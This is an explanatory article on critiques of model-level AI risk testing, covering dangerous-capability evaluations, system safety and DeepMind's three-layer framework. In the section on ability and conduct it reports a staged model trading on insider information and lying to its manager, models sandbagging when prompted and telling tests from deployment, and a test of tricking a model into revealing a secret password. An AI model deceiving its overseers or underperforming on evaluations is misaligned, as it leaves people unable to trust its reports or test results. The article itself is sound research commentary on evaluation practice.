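# Sociotechnical Critiques of Model-Level AI Risk Testing

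## What a model-level risk test measures

A model-level risk test examines what an AI model can do, or will do, apart from the people who will use it and the settings they will use it in. Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind run these tests before they release a new model, and treat the results as evidence about whether release would be dangerous. Government institutes and independent organizations also run their own tests. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. These plans typically base precautions on what a model is found to be able to do.

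Since 2023, critics, including some who work at the same companies, have argued that whether anyone comes to harm depends on who uses the model, in what setting, and with what effects on society, and that such tests miss these factors. Defenders of the tests reply, among other things, that nobody can misuse an ability the model does not have.

### Models, systems and products

In everyday use, "model" and "AI system" mean much the same thing. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between the two unclear in most of them. They define a model narrowly, as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that specifies how those numbers turn an input into an output. They define an AI system as one or more models plus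 an interface to the outside world and the configuration that connects the parts. The system includes any database the model consults and the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of a user's text. Filters that block harmful text are harder to classify because some are themselves trained networks, but Sun and colleagues generally count them as part of the system.

Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other software. A recital of the European Union's AI Act similarly states that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes an AI system. A deployed product is a system that people are using, and its deployment context is the users, purposes, institutions and defenses that surround it.

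The distinction between a model and an app built on it can affect who is held legally responsible. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the app's developers rather than the underlying model because components of the app had caused the model to produce the obscene output. A test of the model alone would not have exercised those components.

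*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), is central to the dispute but uses the terms differently. In it, "AI system" means a base model that is ready to go into a product and that developers may have fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose), fitted with filters, or both. So when the paper says that evaluating an AI system in isolation is insufficient, "AI system" means roughly what other writers call the model.

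Companies are no more consistent in how they label their reports, so readers can't reliably tell from a report's title what the company tested. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and switched to "system cards" with GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept the label "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, though the card describes safety filters that belong to the product.

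### From a threat to a release decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a model-level test for an ability that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping with a cyberattack. Evaluators start from a threat and work out the steps by which a model could contribute to it. They turn the difficult steps into tasks, test the model on them, and compare its score with a threshold. Whoever controls the model's release then decides whether to go ahead and with what protections.

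The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), would like evaluators to decide in advance which results count as crossing each threshold. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* presents this as a long-term ambition, since the institute had only begun to map the paths to harm.

Questions about failed laboratory experiments are a good example because they are harmless in themselves. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results on two such question sets for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters anyone can download.

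The threat behind the questions is that a model might help someone make a biological weapon. Laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people learn at the bench and seldom write down, and an attacker who lacks it may get stuck when an experiment fails. The questions therefore test whether a model can troubleshoot experiments. Choosing to test this ability requires assumptions about who the attacker is, what that person lacks, and what that person already has, such as a laboratory, materials and time. Companies know that much of the path to catastrophe lies outside the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which describes that path as "involving numerous external elements beyond the frontier AI model".

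The next step is conversion into tasks. ProtocolQA, a question set from the research organization FutureHouse, takes published laboratory protocols and adds errors by changing or dropping a step. An invented example in the same form would give a standard recipe for copying DNA with one heating step set too cool, report that no copies appeared, and ask what to change. The original questions are multiple choice, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a different model, used an 82-question version in that format. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions to require a short written answer, which is harder and closer to what someone working in a lab would ask for. For the second set, TroubleshootingBench, experts submitted more than 100 of their own protocols, and OpenAI kept 52, with three questions on each.

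Both sets assume a fairly capable user, since the model receives the full protocol and an accurate account of what went wrong. A beginner may not notice the failure, may describe it badly, or may have carried out a correct protocol clumsily. The questions are also written as text, while much laboratory troubleshooting starts with looking at something, and OpenAI acknowledges that a text-only model is of limited use there.

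Evaluators running the model must also choose how hard to assume users will push it. OpenAI assumed an adversary with technical skill, strong infrastructure for further training, specialist data and a large computing budget. To look for the upper limit of what the model could do, it trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests, trained it further on web browsing and expert biological data, and ran it at its highest reasoning setting. The AI Security Institute says that if the concern is an inexperienced person, the prompts should show that inexperience. Evaluators might take them from recorded conversations with such people. The two methods can give the same model quite different scores, and neither score is wrong, because each applies to a different kind of user.

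A score also needs a baseline for comparison. For the rewritten ProtocolQA questions, OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. The median expert scored 42 percent and the "consensus" baseline was 54 percent; every model fell below both. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a companion paper from OpenAI, gives the same 54 percent but labels it the score of the expert at the 80th percentile, which may not be the same measure. For TroubleshootingBench, twelve experts answered one question per protocol, and OpenAI used the 80th-percentile score, 36.4 percent, as its indicative threshold. This threshold is coarse, because the 80th percentile of twelve people is roughly the third-best result and each of the 52 questions is worth almost two percentage points.

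A comparison with human scores also depends on who took the test. FutureHouse cautioned that the human baseline for its own benchmark might be unreasonably low for trained molecular biologists. The same model looks more alarming against a weaker group and safer against a stronger one. On a related set of 350 virology questions, every model that OpenAI tested beat the average human score of 40 percent. Taking reassurance from a model scoring below experts also assumes that advice below expert standard would make little difference to the person receiving it, which is far from obvious if that person is a novice.

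Finally, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that even the adversarially trained model did not reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. "High" is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for abilities that create new risks of severe harm. OpenAI also compared the model with DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which people could already download, and found that on most of the biology tests at least one open model scored at or near the same level. It therefore judged that releasing its model was unlikely to advance the biology capabilities of open models by much. Other models were the only factor outside the tested model that this comparison covered.

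A score above a risk threshold does not by itself stop a release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The Next Web (2026) reported that this result led OpenAI to slow the release. OpenAI strengthened its protections before going ahead. Because the model's ability was no longer in doubt, the case for release depended on whether the protections around it would hold.

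The AI Security Institute, itself an evaluator, warns that automated tests do not mirror real-world usage and do not support strong claims on their own. It uses them to decide where to apply slower methods, such as expert probing and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had.

### Ability and conduct

The tests described so far measure what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to perform. Other model-level tests measure what it tends to do. Bengio and colleagues call these capabilities and propensities, and they regard current methods as unreliable for both.

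The same question set can measure either a model's behavior or its knowledge, depending on which version of the model is tested. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that human experts scored about 20 percent on long-form questions about biological threats, while OpenAI's released models scored about zero because they always refused to answer. Their score therefore doesn't measure what they know, and versions of gpt-oss that OpenAI had trained to comply seemed able to assemble the relevant information. The difference is especially important for downloadable models, because a user can train them to stop refusing.

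Many conduct tests are simple. In one, OpenAI put a password in the operator's instructions, told the model to keep it secret, and had a simulated user try to trick the model into revealing it. gpt-oss-120b scored 0.965 out of 1, slightly below the company's earlier o4-mini at 0.982. Other tests act out a scenario. For the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Apollo Research, a British organization that tests models for deception, placed a language model in a simulated company as a stock trader. The model was told that insider trading was illegal, then received messages about looming bankruptcy, then a tip about an unannounced merger. It traded on the tip 70 percent of the time and often lied to its manager afterwards. The AI Safety Institute (2024), which presented the work, stressed that a single staged example does not show how often such behavior would occur in real use.

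A model's conduct can also distort a test of its ability. A model that performs below its true level, which researchers call sandbagging, will look safer than it is. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, with data up to 2025, found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but found no evidence at that time that they did so spontaneously. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment, so good conduct during a test is weaker evidence than it once was. Developers now commonly publish results on ability and conduct together. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (2026) contains both the finding on cyber capability and a suite of alignment evaluations, which test whether the model acts as its developers intend.

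### The critics and the testers

A sociotechnical approach treats technology, the people who use it and the institutions around it as one system. Weidinger and colleagues apply the term "sociotechnical" to AI because making the technology work as intended takes both humans and machines.

Critics who say safety testing examines "the wrong layer" mean that it measures the model, while the harm depends on how the model, its users and their surroundings interact. The same ability may be harmless in one deployment context and dangerous in another, and evaluators cannot distinguish the two from the model's score alone. Few of these critics want to abolish the tests. Weidinger and colleagues, who place model tests in the first of three layers of evaluation, call the tests "critical, but insufficient".

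The objection has two older sources. AI ethics researchers, such as Andrew Selbst and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, study what happens when institutions use AI on real people. System safety engineers, the best known of whom is Nancy Leveson, treat accidents as the result of interactions within a whole system, including those among parts that each work as designed. The DeepMind paper draws on both traditions.

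Company safety teams write most of the thresholds, run most of the tests and advise on release. Independent evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio build tests or check the companies' work. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed OpenAI's method for gpt-oss and made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. Among government institutes, Britain's AI Safety Institute tests companies' models before and after release, but it stated in its first evaluation plan that it did not aim to designate any system "safe" and was not responsible for release decisions.

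These groups overlap despite their dispute. The DeepMind researchers work for a company that builds the models. The British institute's first plan listed effects on individuals and society alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* had already given it the job of developing "sociotechnical infrastructure" for understanding the risks of advanced AI.

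## The argument that safety belongs to whole systems

The broadest criticism of model-level testing comes from system safety, an approach to preventing accidents. Aerospace engineers developed it in the 1950s while working on American intercontinental missiles, according to an interview with MIT professor Nancy Leveson published by MIT News. Its main claim is that safety is a property of the whole arrangement of machines, people and rules, so engineers cannot establish it by checking the parts one at a time.

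### Reliable parts in an unsafe plant

Leveson (2011) argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that safety and reliability are different properties, which engineers often confuse when they assume that accidents will not happen if nothing fails. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which Leveson defines as events involving unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably turn out its product every day while releasing toxins over its neighbors, and a machine that often breaks down can still be safe if it always stops in a harmless state.

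The distinction also applies to single parts. Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, uses the example of a valve. An inspector can determine how reliably the valve opens and closes, but cannot tell whether it is safe without knowing what plant it is in, because the same valve may be harmless in one plant and dangerous in another.

Leveson gives the example of an accident at a chemical plant in England in which no part broke. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water into a condenser that kept the reaction from overheating. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. When a sensor signaled that a gearbox was low on oil, the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls. By coincidence, the catalyst had just gone in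 and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low and the reactor overheated. The relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

The sensor, the computer and the valve all worked as specified, so making any of them more reliable would not have helped. To prevent the accident, someone would have had to notice that a reasonable alarm rule could combine with an ordinary step in the chemistry to produce a dangerous state.

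Checking individual parts worked better when systems were simpler. Engineers could plan for how electromechanical parts would affect one another and test the assembled system thoroughly before anyone used it. Software removed many of the physical limits that had kept designs simple enough to understand. Ten parts that can each be in one of two states have 1,024 possible combinations, and thirty have more than a billion, without counting the different orders in which events can happen.

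Interactions between people and equipment can also cause accidents. In 1995, an American Airlines pilot approaching Cali, Colombia, meant to steer toward a radio beacon called Rozo. The approach chart identified the beacon as "R", so the pilot typed R into the flight computer, which used that letter for a different beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned toward the mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven explanations, including pilot error, the mismatch between chart and computer, poor training and the lack of an international standard. Each explains the turn, but an investigator who stopped at one would leave the other problems uncorrected.

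Leveson's alternative to checking parts is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts identify the losses they want to avoid and the constraints that would prevent them. They then ask who or what enforces each constraint, from equipment up through managers to regulators and legislators. In the English plant, one such constraint would have been that catalyst never goes in without enough cooling water, but nothing enforced it once the alarm sounded.

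The claim that no part failed depends on how one defines failure. Leveson's better-known example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. When the landing legs unfolded, they produced a brief false signal, which engineers knew to be normal. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines, about 130 feet up according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*. This explanation is an inference, because investigators found "compelling evidence" of an early shutdown but had no flight data to confirm it, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. Leveson counts the loss as an accident without a failure because the software followed its requirements. But Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) reported that the official investigations also blamed missing code and inadequate software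 testing. Better testing might have caught the error, but only if it had included the signals that the legs actually produce.

### What the boundary leaves out

Andrew Selbst and four colleagues reached a similar view in AI ethics. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), they criticized abstraction, the computer science habit of describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring what surrounds it. They described five "traps" that even well-meaning designers fall into when they rely on abstraction to make software fair.

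The framing trap is to draw the boundary of an analysis so tightly that it leaves out people who help determine the outcome. Suppose a court uses software to estimate how likely defendants are to commit another crime, and its developers show that the estimates are equally accurate for two groups. If judges follow high scores for one group but overrule high scores for the other, detention will be unequal even though the scores are equally accurate. A test of the software cannot detect this because it doesn't include the judges' decisions.

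The portability trap is to assume that something that works in one setting will work in another. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) give an example from aviation. When Boeing added a subsystem to its 737 MAX 8 airliner, it argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. The airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and fatal crashes followed. The trap is especially relevant to general-purpose AI models because their developers intend them for reuse. The same test results may be used to vouch for a model in a tutoring app, a pharmacy's help line and a programmer's editor.

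Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), a reading list from an American research institute, summarizes the remedy proposed by Selbst and colleagues, which is to draw the boundary to include the people involved and to focus more on the design process than on finished solutions. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) applies the traps to AI safety research. It urges researchers to consider them when first formulating a problem, and argues that the researchers' mathematical tools are themselves interventions in society.

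### Who decides what to test

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took the argument to policymakers in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in July 2023. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on AI models and was planning an international summit. Lazar and Nelson observed that companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They judged the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the current and future dangers of advanced AI.

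Their title raises the question of who has the authority to define safety. Whoever defines it also decides which harms evaluators look for, and in that sense the choice of what to test is political. According to Valenzuela and Harding's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), Lazar made a related point at a Stanford workshop that November, describing safety as a normative goal, one that people have to set. An evaluator who spends the whole budget on weapons and cyberattacks has made a value judgment that those harms take priority over, say, wrongful denials of welfare benefits.

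A dispute over face recognition shows how the choice can affect a single test. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photographs of members of Congress with a set of arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched some members, 40 percent of whom were people of color. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold, the level of certainty at which the software reports a match, lower than the company recommends for such a serious use. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Amazon understood safety as protecting customers who use the product as intended, while the ACLU understood it as protecting people whom the police might misidentify.

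Both sides could in principle agree on how many false matches the software makes at each threshold, but they could not settle by measurement which threshold the test should use. That depends on whether police will follow the manual and on who should bear the harm if they don't. Engineers in Leveson's tradition accept this limit on their authority. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, write that deciding how much risk is acceptable involves moral and political questions, which engineers can inform but cannot answer definitively.

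Some people in the field worry about widening the definition of AI safety. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* reported that one attendee at a meeting of a White House advisory committee feared a wider definition would lump political subjects such as content moderation with non-political ones such as biological weapons. AI safety might then look partisan. The worry has some force, because almost everyone wants to prevent a biological attack, while people disagree about what a chatbot should refuse to discuss. But testing for weapons first still ranks some harms above others, even if most people would accept that ranking. A test's political origin also doesn't make its result inaccurate. For example, the false matches that the ACLU found were real at the threshold it used.

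### The argument in 2026

Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) turned Leveson's work into seven lessons for AI a year before the Google DeepMind paper drew on the same tradition. The idea spread more slowly elsewhere. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the first International AI Safety Report, criticizes the report for endorsing system safety approaches in its third section but leaving them out of its executive summary and recommendations. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) resists making engineering the model for the whole field, because many projects meant to prevent harm from AI do not recognizably use engineering methods.

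*Unsafe at any AUC*, published in July 2026, is the fullest recent statement of the argument. AUC stands for "area under the curve", a common score for how well a model distinguishes between two kinds of case, and the title alludes to Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*. Kroll and colleagues reviewed research on past disasters, including Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, and drew out six lessons that they believe AI developers have not learned:

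- Organizations underestimate risk, often because they overlook how its sources interact.
- Incentives such as growth and profit override safety.
- Permanent haste eats into safety margins.
- Managers discourage bad news.
- Safe components do not guarantee a safe system.
- Designers shift responsibility onto operators and users.

Only the fifth lesson is directly about testing components, which Kroll and colleagues conclude is "necessary but insufficient". Most of the others concern what an organization does with the results. Kroll and colleagues ask what use a test is if executives routinely release products that fail it, and they list safety reviews without the power to block a release among the symptoms they see in AI companies. OpenAI decided to slow the release of GPT-6 Astra after a cybersecurity test, which shows that a result can have consequences, but the company itself decided what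 they would be.

Kroll and colleagues also describe a successful approach, site reliability engineering, which large internet companies use to keep complex, constantly changing services running. Managers agree in advance how much downtime they will tolerate, and when a service exceeds that "error budget", its engineers can delay new features. Executives can usually override the rule, but companies deliberately make this difficult. Kroll and colleagues attribute the approach's success to this prior commitment, but caution that success came more easily because the companies themselves lose money when their services go down.

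A weakness of the review is that nearly all its cases ended badly. Haste and suppressed bad news are probably also common in organizations that never had a disaster, and without such organizations for comparison, the review cannot show how much each condition raises the risk. The cases do show that accidents can happen when parts work as intended, but not how often this is the main cause.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) classified 210 safety benchmarks by the risks they cover, how they express those risks and how well their scores connect to real events. A benchmark is a standard set of test items with a scoring rule. Of the 210, 170 use predetermined prompts to test only for known kinds of failure, and just two are designed to find unanticipated kinds. About 68 percent test a single exchange with an isolated model, although much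 real use involves long conversations. Most (79 percent) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which count a mild insult and a dangerous instruction as equal failures. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those include a principled justification for the levels.

Yu and colleagues describe the exact counts as indicative because people classified the benchmarks by hand. Many of the benchmarks test for bias, offensive language or resistance to trick prompts, so the percentages do not apply directly to the dangerous-capability evaluations that inform release decisions.

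The paper also works out how much a score leaves unsaid. One benchmark found that Claude 3 Haiku, an early Anthropic model, refused 97.8 percent of risky requests about self-harm and 84.8 percent of those about sexual content. Yu and colleagues combined such figures with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, using a simple formula:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

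Self-harm accounted for 0.05 percent of real requests and sexual content for 5.93 percent. The formula therefore gives about one unrefused self-harm request in every 90,000 messages and one unrefused sexual request in every 110. A sevenfold difference between the categories in the test becomes a difference of about 800-fold in use. The paper reports a much lower figure for sexual content than its own formula yields, but correcting it doesn't change the conclusion. The formula does not measure severity, so it can't show which category does more harm.

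In a second exercise, the team tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each fell below the standard for a good response 12.5 percent of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as great for OpenAI's model, largely because the team put that model's share of teenage use at 59 percent and Anthropic's at 3 percent. These figures illustrate a method and are not counts of injured teenagers. Another language model graded the responses, and its ratings exactly matched an expert's on 77 percent of a sample of 30.

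### Does the conclusion follow?

Put as briefly as possible, the argument runs:

1. Whether a model causes harm depends on how it interacts with users, other software and institutions.
2. A model-level test leaves out most of those interactions.
3. So a model-level test cannot, on its own, show that using the model will be safe.

This much is sound, and evaluators such as Britain's AI Safety Institute accept it.

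Critics sometimes go further and suggest that model-level tests reveal little about safety or examine the wrong thing altogether. That conclusion relies on the false premise that if a property belongs to a whole, facts about the parts provide no information about it. Suppose that the amount of harm, H, depends on the model's properties, m, and its deployment context, c. The claim that safety emerges from interactions means that nobody can calculate H from m alone, but H can still change when m changes. In the formula that Yu and colleagues propose, the benchmark's refusal rate is one of the two inputs, and for a given mix of requests, halving the share that the model doesn't refuse halves the exposure.

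Aviation, from which the critics take many of their examples, tests at both levels. Regulators certify engines separately and also require flight tests of the complete aircraft. Both are needed because a test stand can push an engine to extremes that no crew should face, but only a flight shows how the engine behaves on a particular wing. Even together, these tests leave gaps. Kroll and colleagues cite the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which one researcher attributed mainly to how the pilots and the automation interacted, something no certification covered. The usual response to such a gap is to add a test of pilots and automation together while continuing to test engines.

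The Challenger disaster, with which Kroll and colleagues open their paper, also counts against the further claim. At the televised hearings in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman showed that one of the shuttle's rubber seals would fail in the cold. He tested a single part outside the shuttle, and the test revealed a great deal about the danger. Some engineers already knew of the problem and had warned against launching, but NASA had no way of making their warning count. This supports Kroll and colleagues' argument about organizations, but the test of the seal was still informative.

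The critics have a better reply, which is that context can change whether a higher score means more harm or less. Kroll and colleagues observe that more accurate image recognition means fewer misidentified people but also more effective surveillance. The same improvement in m would then reduce harm in one context and increase it in another. In such cases a test result is still informative, but nobody can tell whether it is good or bad news without knowing who will use the model and for what. How often this happens is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies with the harm. For example, it is hard to think of an ordinary setting in which a model's willingness to help with a nerve agent would make people safer.

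The complexity that undermines tests of individual parts also limits tests of whole systems. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that when a system's parts affect one another in unexpected ways and trouble spreads quickly, some accidents are impossible to foresee or prevent. If he is right, a test of the whole system will miss some of them too. Dulac and colleagues reply that engineers can guard against accidents without predicting each one, just as lifeboats help whatever makes a ship sink. They recommend removing hazards, simplifying designs and loosening the links between parts. The argument for system safety therefore supports designing products differently at least as much as it supports larger tests.

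Its methods also need a system with a boundary. A chemical plant has a fence, an operator and a list of things that must not happen. A general-purpose model has thousands of deployments, many of which do not exist when its developer decides whether to release it, and a model that anyone can download has no single operator. Kroll and colleagues favor STAMP but consider it an open question whether the method will work for AI systems, whose behavior comes more from training data than from written rules. They also warn that as such an analysis becomes more detailed, people may more easily mistake passing it for proof that the system is safe.

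## DeepMind's three-layer framework and its count of evaluations

In October 2023, Weidinger and twelve colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the system safety argument into a plan for testing generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video. They proposed examining each risk at three layers, each covering more of the setting in which people use an AI system than the last. They also collected existing safety evaluations and found that the great majority belonged to the first layer. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a platform for testing how models affect people's well-being, draws on the distinction between layers.

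### The three layers

The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, which evaluators study in isolation. Despite its name, the layer covers more than abilities. It also includes how often a model repeats stereotypes or makes factual errors, how much energy it uses, what its training data contain and how well its filters work. For example, a filter against toxic language may remove more text about some groups than about others, and evaluators can discover this without involving users.

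Weidinger and colleagues list three methods for this layer: human annotation, in which people rate a model's outputs against set criteria; benchmarking; and adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful output. All three have known weaknesses. Raters from different backgrounds often judge the same output differently, and companies' raters seldom represent the wider population. A benchmark may not measure what its name suggests; for example, one test for harmful stereotypes included the association between "Norwegian" and "salmon". Red teamers are limited by their own imagination, and new failures are typically found only after the public gets access.

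The human interaction layer is about the people who use an AI system or encounter its output. Evaluators ask whether the system works for these people, whether it works worse for some groups, and whether using it changes what people believe or do. Behavioral experiments isolate one cause under controlled conditions, for example to test whether a humanlike manner makes people trust a system too much. User research examines a particular product, for example by asking people to think aloud while they use it under observation. Passive monitoring tracks what people do on a live service, which is realistic but rarely shows cause and effect. The layer also includes harm to the workers who label data, some of whom have to look at disturbing material.

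Evaluations at this layer must study the experience or behavior of human participants, so asking experts to grade a chatbot's answers does not qualify. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes one such case, in which Google had specialists judge whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The grades measured the models' accuracy but not what the specialists, or anyone less expert, could have done with the answers.

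In 2023, Weidinger and her co-authors considered simulated users too immature to rely on. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, instead separate interactive from static tests by whether a test follows a conversation as it develops or measures its effect on the user. Under this definition, a test with a program playing a realistic user can be interactive, while a study in which people see only single replies is still static.

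The systemic impact layer covers effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment. Some of these appear only when many people use the same system. Writers who all rely on one model, for example, may produce more similar work, which nobody would notice by studying one writer. Evaluators can run a pilot in a single hospital or business, assess impacts before or after a wider release, or use forecasts and simulations.

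Each approach has a drawback. A pilot may find a benefit that disappears at scale. For example, a firm whose staff write faster with an AI tool may win customers from its rivals, but not if the rivals adopt the same tool. An assessment after the fact comes too late to prevent the harm it documents. Forecasters can compare a model's abilities with the tasks that make up a job, but they cannot tell from this whether the worker will become more productive or be out of work. Tracing society-wide effects to one AI system is hard even with good data.

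Evaluators can work at all three layers before release. While a company is still planning a model, they can examine its proposed training data, study the psychology of trust in machines, and look at the economic effects of comparable technologies. The layers need not be evaluated in order, and Weidinger and colleagues do not rank them by importance.

The boundaries between the layers are gradual. Red teaming is a capability method, but it becomes a study of human interaction if researchers record how hard it was for the tester to get harmful help. A model's energy use per answer belongs to the capability layer, while a data center's effect on the local water supply belongs to the systemic layer. The layers also affect one another. For example, the opinions of the people who label data shape the model that others later use.

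Capability tests are essential to this framework. Weidinger and her co-authors describe them as an early indicator of harm and want developers to begin them when planning a model. They consider the tests insufficient because a score is only a proxy for harm that occurs outside the test.

### Misinformation and hazardous information

Weidinger and colleagues show how the layers work together by applying them to misinformation. The term is too broad to measure directly, so they break it into different, narrower concepts at each layer.

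At the capability layer, the obvious concept to measure is factual accuracy. Evaluators can check a model's statements automatically against Wikipedia, or use TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch models repeating falsehoods learned from human writing. Evaluators also need to measure credibility, or how believable an output is, because some false outputs, such as a video of a cat scuba diving, would mislead hardly anyone. Automated scores that compare generated images with real ones are poor predictors of how realistic people find the generated images. A third concept is relevance to society. For example, a fake video of police brutality is likely to do more damage just before an election. Journalists and fact-checkers would have to help define what counts as relevant.

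At the human interaction layer, researchers test whether people can tell true content from false and whether the content changes their beliefs or behavior. Some harms are visible only at this layer. For example, studies of social media suggest that when a platform labels some items as false, people become more likely to believe unlabeled items. A labeling tool could therefore work as intended and still leave some users worse informed.

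At the systemic layer, researchers can track public trust in the media over several years or measure how much false synthetic content is circulating. One study compared activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, between places with different levels of access to an AI system. Weidinger and her co-authors also include tests of watermarks, the hidden signals that identify AI-generated content. That is an odd choice, because evaluators can test a watermark's technical properties, such as whether it survives cropping, without studying society.

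The example shows what to measure but gives no rule for combining the results. Suppose a new model makes more factual errors than its predecessor, but users catch more of them because the product displays its sources. Whether to release it depends on how many people will see the remaining errors and how serious those errors are.

The paper's treatment of hazardous information is much shorter and closer to what companies test before release. At the capability layer, evaluators check whether a model can produce harmful biological information. At the human interaction layer, they might estimate how likely people are to follow dangerous instructions by accident, for instance when using a model as a laboratory assistant. They might also measure how hard it is for people to deliberately use a dangerous ability. At the systemic layer, they might model how a new biological hazard could spread.

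Distinguishing accidents from attacks is useful because a test designed around a determined attacker would probably miss accidents caused by a careless chemist. The measure of difficulty resembles an uplift study but lacks a comparison with existing tools.

The systemic layer also contributes different evidence in the two examples. Researchers can observe falling trust in the media after an AI system is released, and companies may still have time to respond. Evaluators cannot wait to observe the harm from a new pathogen, because the aim is to prevent it, so they have only forecasts and simulations. The systemic layer therefore provides the least direct measurement of the most catastrophic risks.

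### A simpler division

In June 2023, four months before the DeepMind paper, about thirty researchers from companies, universities and civil society published *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023). The paper divides evaluation into what evaluators can test in a base system, which has no set purpose yet, and what they can study only in a social setting.

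The framework has seven categories for the base system: bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, privacy, environmental impact, financial costs, and the labor of the people who label and moderate data. It has five social categories: trust and autonomy; inequality, marginalization and violence; concentration of authority; labor and creativity; and the wider environment. Each base category connects to at least one social category. For instance, unequal performance across languages can be one reason some communities get worse medical advice.

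Solaiman and colleagues give a good reason to test a base system even though harm depends on context: the tests can reveal patterns that would be unacceptable in any context. For example, a model that reproduces people's medical records from its training data is faulty whichever product it goes into.

DeepMind's scheme divides the social side in two, which helps because an experiment with 200 users and a study of the national labor market require different skills. DeepMind's scheme and Solaiman's also sort some of the same work differently. Solaiman's group puts the treatment of data workers under the base system, while DeepMind's puts it under human interaction. In the 2024 revision of their paper, Solaiman and her co-authors put tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons under a social category, concentration of authority, but DeepMind's researchers would class most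 of those tests as capability evaluations. The number of evaluations that count as social therefore depends partly on the scheme.

### The survey and its figures

For their count, Weidinger and colleagues gathered all the relevant evaluations that they and their reviewers knew of up to October 10, 2023. They included academic papers and online reports that contained an evaluation and reported results for a generative AI system. An evaluation could be a set of inputs with a metric, such as a benchmark, or the application of a method, such as a red-teaming exercise or a user study. They left out applicable tests that no one had yet used on generative AI.

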